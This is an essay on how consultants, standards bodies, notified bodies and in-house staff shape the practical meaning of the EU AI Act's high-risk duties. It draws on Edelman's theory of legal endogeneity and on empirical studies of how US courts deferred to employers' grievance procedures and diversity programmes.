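# How compliance intermediaries reshape the meaning of AI regulation in practice

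## Who turns the EU AI Act's duties into everyday practice?

A compliance intermediary is a person or body between a regulator and the organisations it regulates that interprets, specifies, sells or checks compliance with the law. Intermediaries include consultants, law firms, auditors, certifiers, software vendors, standards bodies and companies' own compliance staff. They matter most where the law states duties broadly, because someone then has to work out what meeting those duties involves. Researchers who studied American discrimination law, and later the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), have argued that intermediaries can change what a law means. In their account, organisations adopt policies, offices and audits that signal attention to the law, and courts or regulators come to accept these as actual compliance. The EU's AI Act raises the question of whether intermediaries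 will change the meaning of AI regulation in the same way.

The European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, entered into force in August 2024. Under Article 1, its purpose is to improve the EU's internal market and promote trustworthy AI while protecting health, safety and fundamental rights. The legislators banned a few practices, such as social scoring, and attached the main safety duties to AI systems they called high-risk.

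An AI system can count as high-risk in two ways. The first is through Annex III of the Act, which lists uses in eight areas, including employment, education, essential services, law enforcement and biometrics. The European Commission's public overview, *AI Act*, gives CV-sorting software and exam scoring as examples. The second is through product safety law. AI that is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, is high-risk if older EU legislation already requires an outside body to check that product before sale. AI in robot-assisted surgery is a typical case. *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* (Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues, 2026) explains that an Annex III system is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm, for instance because it performs only a narrow procedural task.

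The EU AI Act places most of its duties on the provider, the party that develops a system and puts it on the market, and fewer on the deployer, the party that uses the system in its work.

### What the duties leave open

A provider must manage the system's risks throughout its life (Article 9), train and test it on data of adequate quality (Article 10), and write technical documentation that demonstrates compliance (Article 11). The system must keep logs (Article 12), come with instructions that deployers can understand (Article 13), allow effective human oversight (Article 14), and be accurate, robust and secure against attack (Article 15). The provider also needs a quality management system, which is a set of documented policies and procedures for controlling how it builds and maintains its products (Article 17).

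Under Article 9, a company that sells software for ranking job applicants must identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks, which might include the software ranking older applicants below equally qualified younger ones. It must reduce that risk through design "in as far as technically feasible", add controls for what it cannot remove, and test the software against metrics and thresholds defined in advance. Any remaining risk must be "judged to be acceptable". The European Commission's *Article 9*, which reproduces the current legal text, contains no figure for acceptable risk and does not specify who judges it.

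Article 15 is just as open to interpretation. The company's software needs an "appropriate level of accuracy" and must be "as resilient as possible" against errors, according to the European Commission's *Article 15*. The provider declares the accuracy level and the metric in its instructions for use. The company could measure accuracy by how often its ranking matches recruiters' past choices, or by how well the people it favours later do in the job, and a tool can score well on one measure and badly on the other. The Commission only has to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, identified legal shortcomings in the Article's provisions on both subjects, and engineers at the appliedAI Institute, in *Accuracy, Robustness and Cybersecurity*, say that the Act does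 not clearly define its main terms.

The Act's vagueness is deliberate. Since 1985 EU product laws have stated only "essential requirements" and left the technical detail to standards bodies, as the European Commission explained in a reply to the European Ombudsman. This approach is reasonable, since no single accuracy figure could suit both a CV sorter and a surgical robot. Critics object to who supplies the detail. Smuha and Yeung (2025) argue in their chapter *The European Union's AI Act* that the Act hands critical regulatory tasks to providers without adequate oversight. According to *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), the Act relies more heavily than earlier EU frameworks on instruments that industry helps to shape, and providers keep considerable discretion even after those instruments exist.

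### Standards and the check before sale

The gap is filled mainly by harmonised standards, which are technical standards that a European standards body writes at the European Commission's request to support an EU law. For the AI Act, the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, the European committees for standardisation and for electrotechnical standardisation, to write them. Their joint committee on AI, JTC 21, includes experts from industry, academia and civil society. The Commission's *General FAQ* lists ten areas for the standards to cover, which closely match the Act's duties: risk management, data, logging, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity, quality management and conformity assessment.

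Following a harmonised standard is voluntary, but providers have a strong reason to do it. Once the Commission has reviewed a finished standard and cited it in the EU's Official Journal, a system that follows it "shall be presumed to be in conformity" with the requirements the standard covers, according to the provision reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 40*. This presumption of conformity shifts the burden of proof. Our applicant-ranking company would no longer have to persuade an authority from scratch that its remaining risk is acceptable. It could point to the standard, and an authority that disagreed would have to show that the system still falls short.

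Other documents, even official-looking ones, lack this effect. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI within an organisation, is already in use, but the Commission considers its goals and definitions inconsistent with the quality management system that the Act requires. If harmonised standards are inadequate, the Commission can write "common specifications" under *Article 41* of the Act.

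Before a high-risk system goes on sale, it must undergo a conformity assessment, which is a check that it meets the requirements. Under the European Commission's *Article 43*, providers in seven of the eight Annex III areas, including employment, education and law enforcement, carry out this assessment themselves. In this procedure, called "internal control", the provider verifies its own quality management system and examines its own technical documentation.

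A notified body is a certifier, often private, that a member state has approved to carry out conformity assessments. Among Annex III systems, only biometric ones may need assessment by a notified body. A provider that has fully applied the relevant harmonised standards may choose internal control instead. If a provider has applied them only in part, or has none to apply, it must go to a notified body (or, where police or immigration authorities will use the system, to a public authority that takes the notified body's place). A new standard can therefore remove the requirement for an outside check. The Commission has the power to extend outside assessment to the other seven Annex III areas, after considering how well internal control works and whether enough notified bodies are available.

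For AI in regulated products, the manufacturer follows the procedure in the product's own legislation, say for lifts or medical devices, and adds the AI Act's requirements to it. Where that legislation lets a manufacturer avoid an outside check by applying harmonised standards, the manufacturer may do so only if it has also applied standards or common specifications covering all the AI requirements. Jacobs and colleagues, who work at Germany's national accreditation body, mapped these procedures and found that several included no audit of the manufacturer's quality management system. A 2026 amendment now requires one. They also made a deeper criticism, which still applies, that putting AI into a product that never needed an outside check does not make it high-risk, however much danger the AI adds, because a product's category depends on whether older law already required such a check.

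### When the duties apply

None of the high-risk duties applies yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for Annex III systems and August 2027 for AI in regulated products. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively, partly because standards were late. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a regularly updated briefing, CEN and CENELEC had published one harmonised standard, on quality management, by October 2026 and were still developing the rest.

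The same Regulation narrowed the scope of the duties. It moved machinery to a group of products that the high-risk requirements do not directly govern. It also reworded the exemption for older systems, so a hiring tool on the market before December 2027 will be exempt unless its design changes significantly after that date. Providers and deployers of systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030, whether or not the design changes.

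Other parts of the Act already apply. The original bans and a duty to promote "AI literacy" among staff took effect in February 2025, and the rules for general-purpose models, the large models behind chatbots, took effect in August 2025. Most of the remaining provisions followed on 2 August 2026, including transparency rules for AI-generated content and the presumption of conformity, which so applies before the high-risk duties it is meant to ease. A ban on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or non-consensual intimate images took effect on 2 December 2026.

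The wording of the AI literacy duty has changed. Companies originally had to take measures to ensure, as best they could, a sufficient level of AI literacy. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026), they now have to take measures to support the development of that literacy, and need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. A company that runs a sensible training course has arguably met the duty, regardless of what its staff learn.

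### The people in between

Companies are therefore preparing for their duties before most of the standards are finished. In mid-2026, the Future of Privacy Forum wrote that several member states had yet to appoint the authorities that will supervise these companies. Much of the practical advice has to come from other sources.

*Theorizing Regulatory Intermediaries* (Abbott, Levi-Faur and Snidal, 2017) adds a central third party, the intermediary, to the conventional model of a regulator that makes rules and a target that must follow them. In this regulator-intermediary-target (RIT) model, intermediaries supply expertise, help to put rules into effect, monitor targets and build trust. Either the regulator or the target may bring one in, as *Intermediaries in Regulatory Governance* (2015), by the same three scholars, had noted. The model therefore covers a consultant working for a company as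 well as a certifier working for the state. Their concluding article, *Enriching the RIT framework*, stresses that intermediaries pursue their own goals and that it matters who selects them, and how.

Under the AI Act, the regulators are the Commission, its AI Office and the national authorities, and the targets are providers and deployers. In-house compliance staff fit the model awkwardly because they are part of the target, but they do the same interpretive work as outside intermediaries.

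| Intermediary | Who pays | What it decides | Legal effect under the Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standards bodies | Organisations that send experts, with some EU grants | Which tests, records and procedures satisfy a requirement | Presumption of conformity, once the Commission cites the standard |
| Notified bodies | The provider under assessment | Whether a system passes, where the Act requires an outside check | The provider cannot lawfully sell a system that fails |
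| Auditors | Usually the company under audit | Whether practice matches a chosen benchmark | None in itself |
| Consultants and law firms | The client | Which duties apply and what to do first | None |
| Software vendors | The subscribing company | Which checks and documents make up a complete file | None |
| In-house staff | The provider or deployer | How a duty enters design, testing and sign-off | For most Annex III systems, their assessment is the conformity assessment |

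Providers pay the notified bodies that assess their AI systems. A member state approves each body, which must be competent and independent, but a biometrics provider can choose among them. When the AI Office is responsible for an outside assessment, as it is for certain systems built on a company's own general-purpose model, the notified body acts on the Commission's behalf, but the provider still pays it directly. The AI Office may also appoint independent auditors to help it monitor such systems. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) warns of a serious conflict of interest when an auditing firm hired by a company also works as a consultant. Public bodies also fill in some of the Act's details. *Bathtubs, Boundaries, and Sandboxes* (2026) classes the AI Office with the standards bodies when the Office writes guidelines and codes of practice.

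Consultants, law firms and vendors have no formal say in what the Act means, but they offer guidance that a busy company can use. *EU AI Act Update* (2026), from the law firm Orrick, condenses the amended Act into eight changes to prioritise and takes five minutes to read. In *EU AI Act Article 9 Risk Management System*, the compliance-software vendor Secure Privacy advises that a company must document who judged a risk acceptable, on what basis, and when somebody would revisit that judgment. This is a sensible reading of the duty to keep a documented risk management system, but the vendor added those three items, which are not in Article 9.

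*Article 15*, a checklist from the German research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS, translates the AI Act article of the same name into items that a company can answer yes or no and items that need judgment in context. Most of the yes-or-no items concern records, such as whether the company has documented error rates and completed robustness test reports. Whether the accuracy threshold suits the system's intended use, which the Act left open, remains a matter of judgment.

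The provider's own employees usually have to decide what the Act's duties mean in practice. *MARLA* (2026) says each duty must become a test or procedure, which requires a lawyer who understands the obligation, an engineer who can design the assessment and someone who knows the setting in which the system will run. In practice, engineers often rely on their understanding of the system and lawyers on their reading of the legal text, and the two groups communicate poorly. General guidance is of limited help because much of it, according to *Engaged AI Governance* (2026), makes recommendations for the organisation but doesn't address the development team's daily work. *MARLA* also warns that results will be hard to compare if every company devises its own tests and procedures. For example, two providers of near-identical hiring tools could each complete a careful assessment, with one testing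 for age bias and the other for agreement with past recruiters.

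## How can the organisations a law governs come to define what it means?

Both providers could sincerely believe they had complied, and the Act's wording alone would not settle which was right. Lauren Edelman, an American sociologist of law, spent decades studying what happens when a law is that open to interpretation. She argued that the organisations under the law gradually work out a meaning among themselves, which courts then adopt. She called this process legal endogeneity ("endogenous" means produced from within), because the law takes its meaning from the practices of the organisations it governs. The more usual view is that legislators and judges make the law from outside, and organisations obey it or break it.

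Edelman developed the theory from the Civil Rights Act of 1964, whose Title VII forbids employers to discriminate by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. In *Legal Environments and Organizational Governance* (1990), she showed that civil rights law had pushed employers to create grievance procedures for non-union staff. *Legal Ambiguity and Symbolic Structures* (1992) explained why vague laws have such effects. With Christopher Uggen and Howard Erlanger, she studied how courts treated grievance procedures in *The Endogeneity of Legal Regulation* (1999). Her book *Working Law* (2016) brought this work together.

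### From a vague statute to a court ruling

The process starts with an ambiguous law. Seron (2018), in a review also titled *Working Law*, points out that Congress neither defined discrimination in Title VII nor specified what evidence would prove it. An employer with few women in senior posts could not tell from the statute whether it was breaking the law. According to Talking About Organizations' *Organizations and Law* (2024), the notes to a podcast episode on Edelman's work, her 1992 article named two more features that leave organisations to define compliance: such laws regulate an organisation's procedures and provide only weak enforcement.

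Few managers fill the gap by reading statutes and cases. Most learn about the law from personnel staff, company lawyers, management consultants and the insurers who sell cover against employment claims. These intermediaries benefit when the law looks dangerous, because employers then need them more. In 1992, Edelman, Abraham and Erlanger studied how they portrayed a doctrine that let dismissed employees sue for breach of an implied contract. Personnel journals repeatedly gave half a million dollars as a typical jury award, without any authority for the figure. The researchers then surveyed actual verdicts in the two states most sympathetic to employees. The median award was $93,750 in California and $100,000 in Michigan, and even the means, which a few large awards pull upwards, were below $190,000. Managers who wrote for the journals exaggerated more than lawyers did, so the threat seems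 to have been more inflated in accounts by people who knew less about the law. Edelman (2004) reports these findings in *Legal Endogeneity and the Limits of Equal Opportunity*, a draft workshop paper, and cautions that they concern only one doctrine.

Worried employers at first copied the state. They wrote anti-discrimination rules that resembled statutes, opened equal-opportunity offices that resembled government agencies, and set up grievance procedures that resembled courts. Edelman called these symbolic structures, meaning policies, offices, training courses, audits or documents that signal attention to a law, whether or not they work. According to Seron, government bodies devised the early ones. Federal contractors, colleges and universities then adopted them, and other private employers followed. Large employers, those close to the public sector and those with a specialised personnel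 department felt the most pressure to do so. In Edelman's national survey, few employers created a discrimination grievance procedure just after 1964, but the rate climbed steeply in the mid-1970s. Early adopters often acted strategically, to look legitimate, while later ones adopted what respectable employers already had. By then many people equated the structures with compliance, although no statute required them.

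Somebody then has to run these structures, and usually that person is a manager. Managerialisation is the recasting of legal duties in terms of business aims such as efficiency and lower litigation risk. Edelman's 2004 paper describes four forms of it:

- Employers rewrite the law in their own policies. When courts began to let dismissed staff sue over implied contracts, employers added clauses specifying that staff worked "at will", which meant that a manager could dismiss them without giving a reason.
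- Employers cut a structure off from the decisions it should affect, for instance by appointing an affirmative action officer who has no authority. Edelman called this decoupling.
- Complaint handlers treat an allegation of discrimination as a personality clash or a case of poor management, and resolve it with a transfer, training or counselling. The employee may go away satisfied, but nobody has asked whether the employer broke the law.
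- Managers change the vocabulary. By the early 1990s "diversity" had largely replaced "civil rights" and "affirmative action" in management journals. Its meaning gradually stretched from race and sex to lifestyle, communication style, dress and taste in food.

Organisations usually act deliberately when they use at-will clauses or appoint officers without power. Their handling of complaints and change of vocabulary are subtler, and Edelman thought both could grow out of sincere efforts to comply.

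Symbolic structures also affect the people the law protects. An employee who sees a policy, an office and a hearing may conclude that the employer is fair and that a lost promotion was bad luck. Seron describes experimental research in which participants rated a company as fair after seeing its diversity statement, even though they also saw data showing that it failed to promote women and minorities. Symbols can also create distrust. Edelman noted that employees compare an employer's symbols with its conduct, and that a visible gap makes them sceptical of both the employer and legal rights, which does little to encourage them to sue. Lawyers also screen out some cases. An employee who never used the internal grievance procedure will find it harder to get a lawyer, even with good reason to avoid it, while the employer's lawyer presents the same procedure to the court as compliance.

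The chain ends with deference, which means that a court or regulator infers compliance from the presence of a structure without checking that it works. Edelman's clearest example is the grievance procedure. In the 1970s and early 1980s, personnel professionals told employers that judges would regard one as evidence of fair treatment. This was mostly wrong at the time. In most discrimination cases, courts held employers responsible for their employees' wrongdoing even if the employers didn't know about it, so a procedure was no defence. Edelman, Uggen and Erlanger called the belief a "rational myth". Then the courts made it true. In *Meritor Savings Bank v. Vinson* (1986), the Supreme Court suggested that an effective grievance procedure might protect an employer from liability for sexual harassment. In two 1998 cases, *Faragher* and *Ellerth*, it ruled that an employee's failure to use the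 procedure might protect an employer when a supervisor was the harasser.

The order of events fits the theory but does not prove it, because the justices may have wanted to reward employers for preventing harassment, whatever employers were already doing. Edelman cites another case in which courts adopted a justification from employers rather than an office or a policy. In research by Nelson and Bridges on unequal pay, employers argued that they paid women less than men because the market did. Over time, judges accepted this argument and did not examine how employers' own practices had widened the gap.

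### Reference, relevance and deference

When a dismissed worker sues for race discrimination, the court's opinion can mention a symbolic structure, such as the employer's grievance procedure, without deferring to it. Edelman, Krieger and colleagues (2011) therefore distinguished three degrees of influence when they coded a sample of federal discrimination opinions for *When Organizations Rule*.

| Degree | What the judge does | Example |
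|---|---|---|
| Reference | Mentions the structure | The opinion recounts that the worker filed an internal grievance |
| Relevance | Treats the structure as bearing on whether discrimination occurred | The opinion counts the procedure among the evidence about the employer's motives |
| Deference | Infers from the structure that there was no discrimination, without examining its quality | The opinion concludes that an employer with such a procedure treated the worker fairly |

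A judge can sensibly treat a grievance procedure as relevant, then examine it and find it inadequate, as the Supreme Court did in *Meritor*. The bank's procedure required a victim to complain to her alleged harasser, and the Court held that it was not good enough to protect the bank. A judge defers when they accept a procedure without examining it. The researchers could look for that examination only in the written opinion, so they would count a judge as deferring even if the judge had checked the procedure carefully but left this out of the opinion.

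### Why nobody has to plan it

The law can fail without any of these people wanting it to. Personnel managers want to protect their employer and raise the standing of their profession, employers want to look as respectable as their competitors, and judges want to decide hard cases despite having limited evidence.

Krieger, Best and Edelman (2015), in *When "Best Practices" Win, Employees Lose*, suggest that judges defer partly through a mental shortcut. Many discrimination cases depend on what the employer intended, which judges cannot observe directly. A formal procedure makes a judge think of a rational and fair employer, and that impression influences the judge's view of the motive unless the judge has the time and inclination to test it. Most federal judges have also held leadership positions in organisations and represented large ones as lawyers, so these procedures look familiar and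 reasonable to them. Krieger and colleagues based this explanation on general research on how judges think and did not test it on the judges in their sample. They did find that deference hurt employees most in opinions by liberal judges, which is hard to explain if judges defer simply because they favour business.

The company from the last section, which sells software for ranking job applicants, illustrates how legal endogeneity differs from better-known ways to escape a law. If the company persuaded legislators to take hiring tools off the AI Act's high-risk list, that would be lobbying, and the text of the law would change. If officials went easy on the company because they hoped to work in the industry one day, that would be regulatory capture. The text would stay the same, but the regulator would have stopped serving the public. If the company sold its software without a conformity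 assessment, it would be breaking the law, and a competent inspector could prove it.

Suppose the company and all its competitors adopt an annual bias review that never changes a ranking. Consultants recommend the review, trade journals call it best practice, and an honest inspector who has seen it at forty companies accepts it as adequate risk management. Nobody has rewritten the law, but the duty now requires less than it did because no authority would still consider the company in breach.

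These processes can still reinforce one another. *Let's Talk* (Krawiec, 2019), an essay that applies Edelman's theory to financial regulation, describes how powerful institutions can lobby before a law is made and then influence how everybody interprets it and puts it into practice. Edelman acknowledged that lobbying by organisations had helped to make employment law vague.

### When a symbol also works

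A structure that is "symbolic" in Edelman's sense can also have practical effects. A fire drill, for example, signals that an employer takes safety seriously and teaches people where the exits are. Symbolic compliance means having symbolic structures without achieving what the law is for, while substantive compliance is conduct that does achieve it, such as making fewer discriminatory decisions. A structure can serve either, so its name on an organisation chart doesn't show which kind of compliance it supports.

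Edelman and Petterson studied a national sample of American organisations between 1984 and 1989 and found that equal-opportunity offices did not significantly improve the representation of women or minorities in the workforce. But organisations with such an office were more likely to set up recruitment programmes aimed at these groups, and those programmes were associated with an increase in minority representation. The offices therefore seem to have done some good indirectly. Edelman noted that there was little enthusiasm for civil rights in the late 1980s, and that the same study might have produced different results in another period.

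Legal endogeneity can therefore help as well as harm. If a good practice spreads and a court adopts it as the legal standard, organisations that lag behind have a reason to adopt it too. Managerialisation can also help, because managers may accept as good management an idea they would have resisted as a legal demand. Edelman thought law could bring about significant change indirectly, by altering what people regard as a well-run organisation. She was still gloomy about American workplaces overall, and Seron quotes her conclusion that Americans live in "a symbolic civil rights society".

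Because the theory allows for both good and bad outcomes, it can be made to fit almost anything unless its users are strict about evidence. To call a case harmful, they need to show both that a court or regulator deferred to a structure and that the structure did not work, and counting how many companies have a policy does not show either.

### Power, choice and the missing "when"

Catherine Albiston, who had worked with Edelman on the 2011 study of court opinions, raised several questions about the theory in *Structure, Agency, and Working Law*. The essay was one of three on *Working Law* in the November 2019 issue of *Law & Social Inquiry*. Albiston asked under what conditions symbolic structures might be effective, how power affects which symbols of compliance become accepted, and whether legal reforms could limit the process.

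The question about power exposes a real gap in the account of imitation, which explains why employers all ended up with the same structure but not why they ended up with that particular one. The account describes structures spreading from employer to employer, and it is hard to see who chose them or who lost out. Employers in the 1970s could have settled on something else, such as published hiring targets. But a grievance procedure leaves managers much freer than a target does, and employers had far more money and were far better organised than their employees, so they could do more to promote the option they preferred.

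Edelman published no reply in that issue and died in February 2023, but her earlier work contains part of an answer. She had treated at-will clauses and powerless compliance officers as deliberate strategies, so she did not portray employers as merely following others. She had also chosen employment as her main case partly because American corporations have so much influence over lawmakers and regulators. These remarks bring power into her account, but they do not predict which structure will win.

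Krieger and colleagues cite a 2006 study by Kalev, Dobbin and Kelly on when structures work. Structures raised the number of women and minorities in management when they had tangible goals and somebody would hold the organisation to account for meeting them. One example was an agreement that set targets and deadlines for hiring or promotion, made with the federal office that supervises government contractors. Diversity training, diversity evaluations and networking programmes did little. The finding suggests what a reformer might try, but it came from other researchers' data, and Edelman's theory did not predict it.

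### Three conditions that favour the process

Krawiec takes from *Working Law* three factors that contribute to legal endogeneity: ambiguous law, a lack of clear outcome measures, and the presence of legal intermediaries. A vague duty gives organisations room to interpret it. Without an outcome measure, it is hard to show that a compliance structure has failed, and the simplest thing to check is whether it exists. Intermediaries carry the same model from one organisation to the next, and eventually into court. A speed limit meets none of these conditions. It is a specific number, a camera can measure whether a driver exceeds it, and no consultant will persuade a judge to accept a driver's speed-awareness policy as proof of compliance.

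Krawiec considers all three factors especially prominent in financial regulation, and the legal scholar Ari Waldman has extended the theory to privacy law. The AI Act's high-risk duties also seem to fit the theory. They are vague, have already attracted many intermediaries, and let each provider choose the metric it uses to declare its system accurate.

The AI Act, however, differs importantly from the law in Edelman's case because it requires technical documentation and a quality management system. No American statute required a grievance procedure, so a judge who gave an employer credit for merely having one was adding to the law. An authority that accepts a complete file as meeting the AI Act's duty to keep one is just applying the Act. It would be deferring, in Edelman's sense, only if it also took the file as proof that the provider had reduced the system's risks to an acceptable level,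 without examining how the system behaved.

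## What happened to discrimination law inside American workplaces?

Until the late 1950s, American companies discriminated openly and generally offered women and minorities only unskilled jobs with no prospect of promotion, according to *Corporate Diversity Programs* (2012). Title VII outlawed such discrimination in 1964, and presidents separately ordered companies with federal contracts to take affirmative action. These measures had an effect. *Best Practices or Best Guesses?* (Kalev, Dobbin and Kelly, 2006) cites six studies, covering parts of 1966 to 1980, which found that black employment grew faster at federal contractors than at other companies. The contractors' lead shrank from the early 1980s, when the Reagan administration was deregulating.

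Edelman's claim concerned the structures that employers had built in response to civil rights law, though Title VII did not require them. She did not claim, and could not have claimed, that the law itself achieved nothing. Court opinions can show whether judges accepted these structures without checking them. To find out whether the structures worked, researchers need data on whom employers hired and promoted.

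### How the researchers coded deference

By 1996 Edelman had studied every stage of legal endogeneity except the last, deference by the courts. *Creative confluence* (Best, Fang and colleagues, 2024), a memorial essay by her collaborators, describes a lunch at Berkeley where she explained her plan for the missing study to Linda Krieger, a specialist in discrimination law. Krieger thought the plan had a serious problem because it ignored legal doctrine. The law makes a complaint procedure relevant in a harassment case, where a judge would be expected to discuss it, but not in a case about deliberate discrimination. A study that mixed the two would persuade no lawyer, so the team recorded the legal theory behind every claim.

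The researchers searched Westlaw, a legal database, and found about 51,000 federal opinions under Title VII and four other civil rights statutes. They took every fiftieth opinion, and if one did not decide the merits of a discrimination claim, they moved on to the next. This left 1,024 opinions by trial and appeal courts from 1965 to 1999. Law students with at least 100 hours of training read each one, looking for 45 types of structure, including anti-discrimination policies, employee handbooks and redundancy plans.

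Krieger and colleagues explain that the coders recorded deference in three situations:

- The judge never asked whether the structure was adequate. In *Grubb v. W. A. Foote Memorial Hospital* (1984), an appeal court counted it against a dismissed worker that he had not used the hospital's grievance procedure, although the personnel director had told him it would be "useless". The court also accepted that he had lost his job in a "reduction in force", without asking whether there had really been one. He was the only person dismissed.
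- The judge called the structure adequate while reciting facts that showed otherwise. In *Lacy v. Ameritech* (1988), the employer chose whom to lay off with a formal rating system, then changed the system and marked the plaintiff far too low on one criterion. The court dismissed these facts as irrelevant.
- The judge admitted that the structure was deficient and relied on it anyway.

A judge could easily avoid the label. In *McDowell v. Mississippi Power & Light* (1986), a woman said that her employer had denied her a promotion because of her sex, and the company cited its rule against employing relatives together. The court examined the rule, saw that the company had often ignored it for men whose wives worked there, and ruled for her. But even a minimal look at a structure's quality counted as scrutiny, whether or not the judge reached the right answer, so Krieger and colleagues regard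 their figures as a lower bound. The lip-service category required the most judgment, so two coders had to agree on each case, and the main results barely changed when the researchers left those cases out.

### How often judges deferred

Trial judges deferred to at least one structure in 20% to 30% of opinions during the 1970s and 1980s, and in over 35% by 1999. Deference rose more in the appeal courts, from none found before 1980 to almost 30% of opinions by the mid-1990s. Across the whole sample, judges deferred to about half of the structures they used in their reasoning. They examined the other half, approving and rejecting roughly equal numbers.

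The theory predicts this rise, but the rise is weaker evidence for it than it looks. The average opinion in the sample dates from 1990, so the figures for the 1970s are based on comparatively few cases. The percentages are also shares of all opinions, including those in which no structure came up. As more employers adopted grievance procedures and handbooks, more of them could cite these in court, so some of the increase could have happened even if judges had treated such structures the same way throughout.

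Edelman, Krieger and their co-authors reported in *When Organizations Rule* that judges were most likely to defer when the plaintiff lacked clout, and when the legal theory required a ruling on something that nobody could observe directly. The main example is disparate treatment, the claim that an employer deliberately treated someone worse because of race, sex or another protected characteristic. Such claims, which depend on the employer's motive, appeared in 85% of the opinions. According to Best and colleagues, the team found deference in disparate treatment cases, where doctrine gave judges no reason to defer, but not in harassment cases, where lawyers would have expected it. Krieger and colleagues say only that deference was more likely in disparate treatment cases. On either account, judges weren't simply following doctrine when they deferred.

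### What deference cost employees

Employees won at least something in 43% of the opinions. Krieger and colleagues used logistic regression, which estimates how factors change the odds of an outcome, to see how deference related to who won. They controlled for the employee's sex, race and occupational prestige, for backing from a union, government agency or public interest group, and for the type of court, the type of claim and the year.

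The employer's odds of a complete victory roughly tripled with each structure to which a judge deferred. One act of deference would have lowered an employee's chance of winning something from 43% to about 20%. A structure that the judge deferred to without examining helped the employer almost as much as one the judge had examined and approved. The employee's odds fell by 67% in the first case and by about 70% in the second.

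These are correlations, so judges may have decided for the employer first and mentioned the policy afterwards to make the decision look better. Krieger and colleagues offer some good evidence against this. If conservative judges were using policies as an excuse, the effect should have shrunk once the researchers controlled for the judge's politics, but it did not. It also held when they compared opinions by the same judge. They estimate that when a judge deferred to one structure, the employee's odds were about 80% lower if the judge was clearly liberal and about half as high if the judge was clearly conservative.

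They also looked separately at 450 disparate treatment opinions in which the employer had asked for summary judgment, meaning a decision without a trial. At that stage a judge must not draw inferences against the employee. Treating an unexamined policy as a sign of good motives is just such an inference, and a judge who wanted to disguise a decision would be unwise to do it so openly. The effect was as large here as in the full sample, which suggests that judges often did not notice they were making an inference. (The difference between liberal and conservative judges was no longer statistically significant in this smaller group.)

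None of the controls measures how strong the employee's evidence was. If a worker has almost nothing to show that race played a part in a dismissal, the judge has little reason to investigate the employer's disciplinary policy and may mention it in passing. That worker would probably have lost anyway, but the opinion would still count as deference followed by an employer's victory. The tripled odds therefore probably overstate the effect of deference itself, by an unknown amount.

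Krieger and colleagues argue that the direction of causation does not matter for their theory. Whatever the judge's actual reasons, an opinion that credits an untested policy becomes a precedent, and employers learn from it that such policies protect them. This argument is right about what employers learn, but it does not establish the more serious charge that employees lost cases they should have won.

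### The disputes that never reach a judge

Most discrimination complaints end before a judge writes an opinion, often because the parties settle, and the cases that remain are not a representative sample. If employers became better at spotting strong claims and settling them, a growing share of opinions would involve weak claims, which employers win easily. The rate of deference could then rise without any change in how judges think.

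Selection can also hide harm, because Westlaw has no record of employees who gave up after a lawyer turned them away or who never called one. Krieger and colleagues conclude that their sample gives a conservative estimate of the damage to employees' rights. That seems fair for people who gave up early, but it does not address the point about settlements, and court opinions alone cannot show which effect is larger.

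A later project may better test the theory's claim that vague law causes legal endogeneity. In 2017 Edelman began recruiting a team to study about 1,200 disability discrimination cases. The Americans with Disabilities Act of 1990 left many key terms vague, and Congress clarified several of them, including "disability", in 2008. If the claim is right, judges should have relied less on employers' practices after that change. Best and colleagues were still coding cases and cleaning data when they described the project, so they had no results yet.

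### When a complaint procedure became a defence

The Supreme Court's 1998 rulings in *Faragher v. City of Boca Raton* and *Burlington Industries v. Ellerth* set out when a complaint procedure can protect an employer. If a supervisor's harassment ends in a dismissal, a demotion or a similar official act, the employer is liable and has no defence. Otherwise it can escape liability by proving both that it took reasonable care to prevent harassment and correct it promptly, and that the employee unreasonably failed to use the opportunities it provided. The employer can cite its complaint procedure as evidence of reasonable care, and if the employee never used the procedure, it can cite that as evidence that she acted unreasonably.

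A judge who applies the 1998 rulings as written has to ask whether the employer's procedure was any good. In one of those rulings, the Court held the city of Boca Raton liable for the harassment of Beth Ann Faragher, who had worked for it as a lifeguard. The city had a harassment policy but had never distributed it to its beach staff, and the policy did not assure employees that they could complain to somebody other than the harasser.

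Some judges did not examine whether an employer's policy was adequate. In *Leopold v. Baccarat* (2000), decided just after the sample ends, a New York trial court considered a policy that required the plaintiff to report harassment to her immediate supervisor, who was the alleged harasser, and did not protect her from retaliation. Both flaws contradicted guidelines from the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal agency that enforces Title VII. The plaintiff testified that she and several colleagues had been too afraid to complain. The judge called this "conclusory", set the guidelines aside as non-binding and ruled for the employer, writing that "any reasonable policy will do". Fourteen years earlier, in *Meritor*, the Supreme Court had counted the same reporting requirement against the employer, a bank.

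It is still striking that the team found less deference in harassment cases than elsewhere. One plausible reason is that harassment doctrine puts the quality of the procedure in dispute, so the employee's lawyer has to attack it and the judge has to respond. In a disparate treatment case, the policy is in the background, and it may not occur to anyone to challenge it.

The AI Act sets requirements for the quality of the structures it requires companies to have, so it resembles American harassment law more than the disparate treatment cases on which the theory mainly rests. That is a reason to expect less deference to those structures. But an official who reads a provider's technical file will usually have no opposing lawyer to point out its flaws.

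### Did the structures reduce discrimination?

Large private employers in the United States must report the race and sex of their staff to the federal government each year, by broad job category. Kalev and colleagues obtained these reports for 708 workplaces from 1971 to 2002, and surveyed personnel managers by telephone to find out when each workplace had adopted any of seven programmes. This let them compare each workplace before and after a programme began, while adjusting for changes that affected every workplace in a given year. A company's long-standing enthusiasm for diversity would not distort this comparison. However, a new enthusiasm could, for example if a new chief executive set up a committee and also promoted more women.

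The table shows how the odds of a manager belonging to each group changed after adoption. "No clear change" means the result was not statistically significant.

| Programme | White women | Black women | Black men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affirmative action plan | +9% | No clear change | +4% |
| Diversity committee | +19% | +27% | +12% |
| Full-time diversity staff | +11% | +13% | +14% |
| Diversity training | No clear change | −7% | No clear change |
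| Diversity evaluations of managers | +6% | No clear change | −8% |
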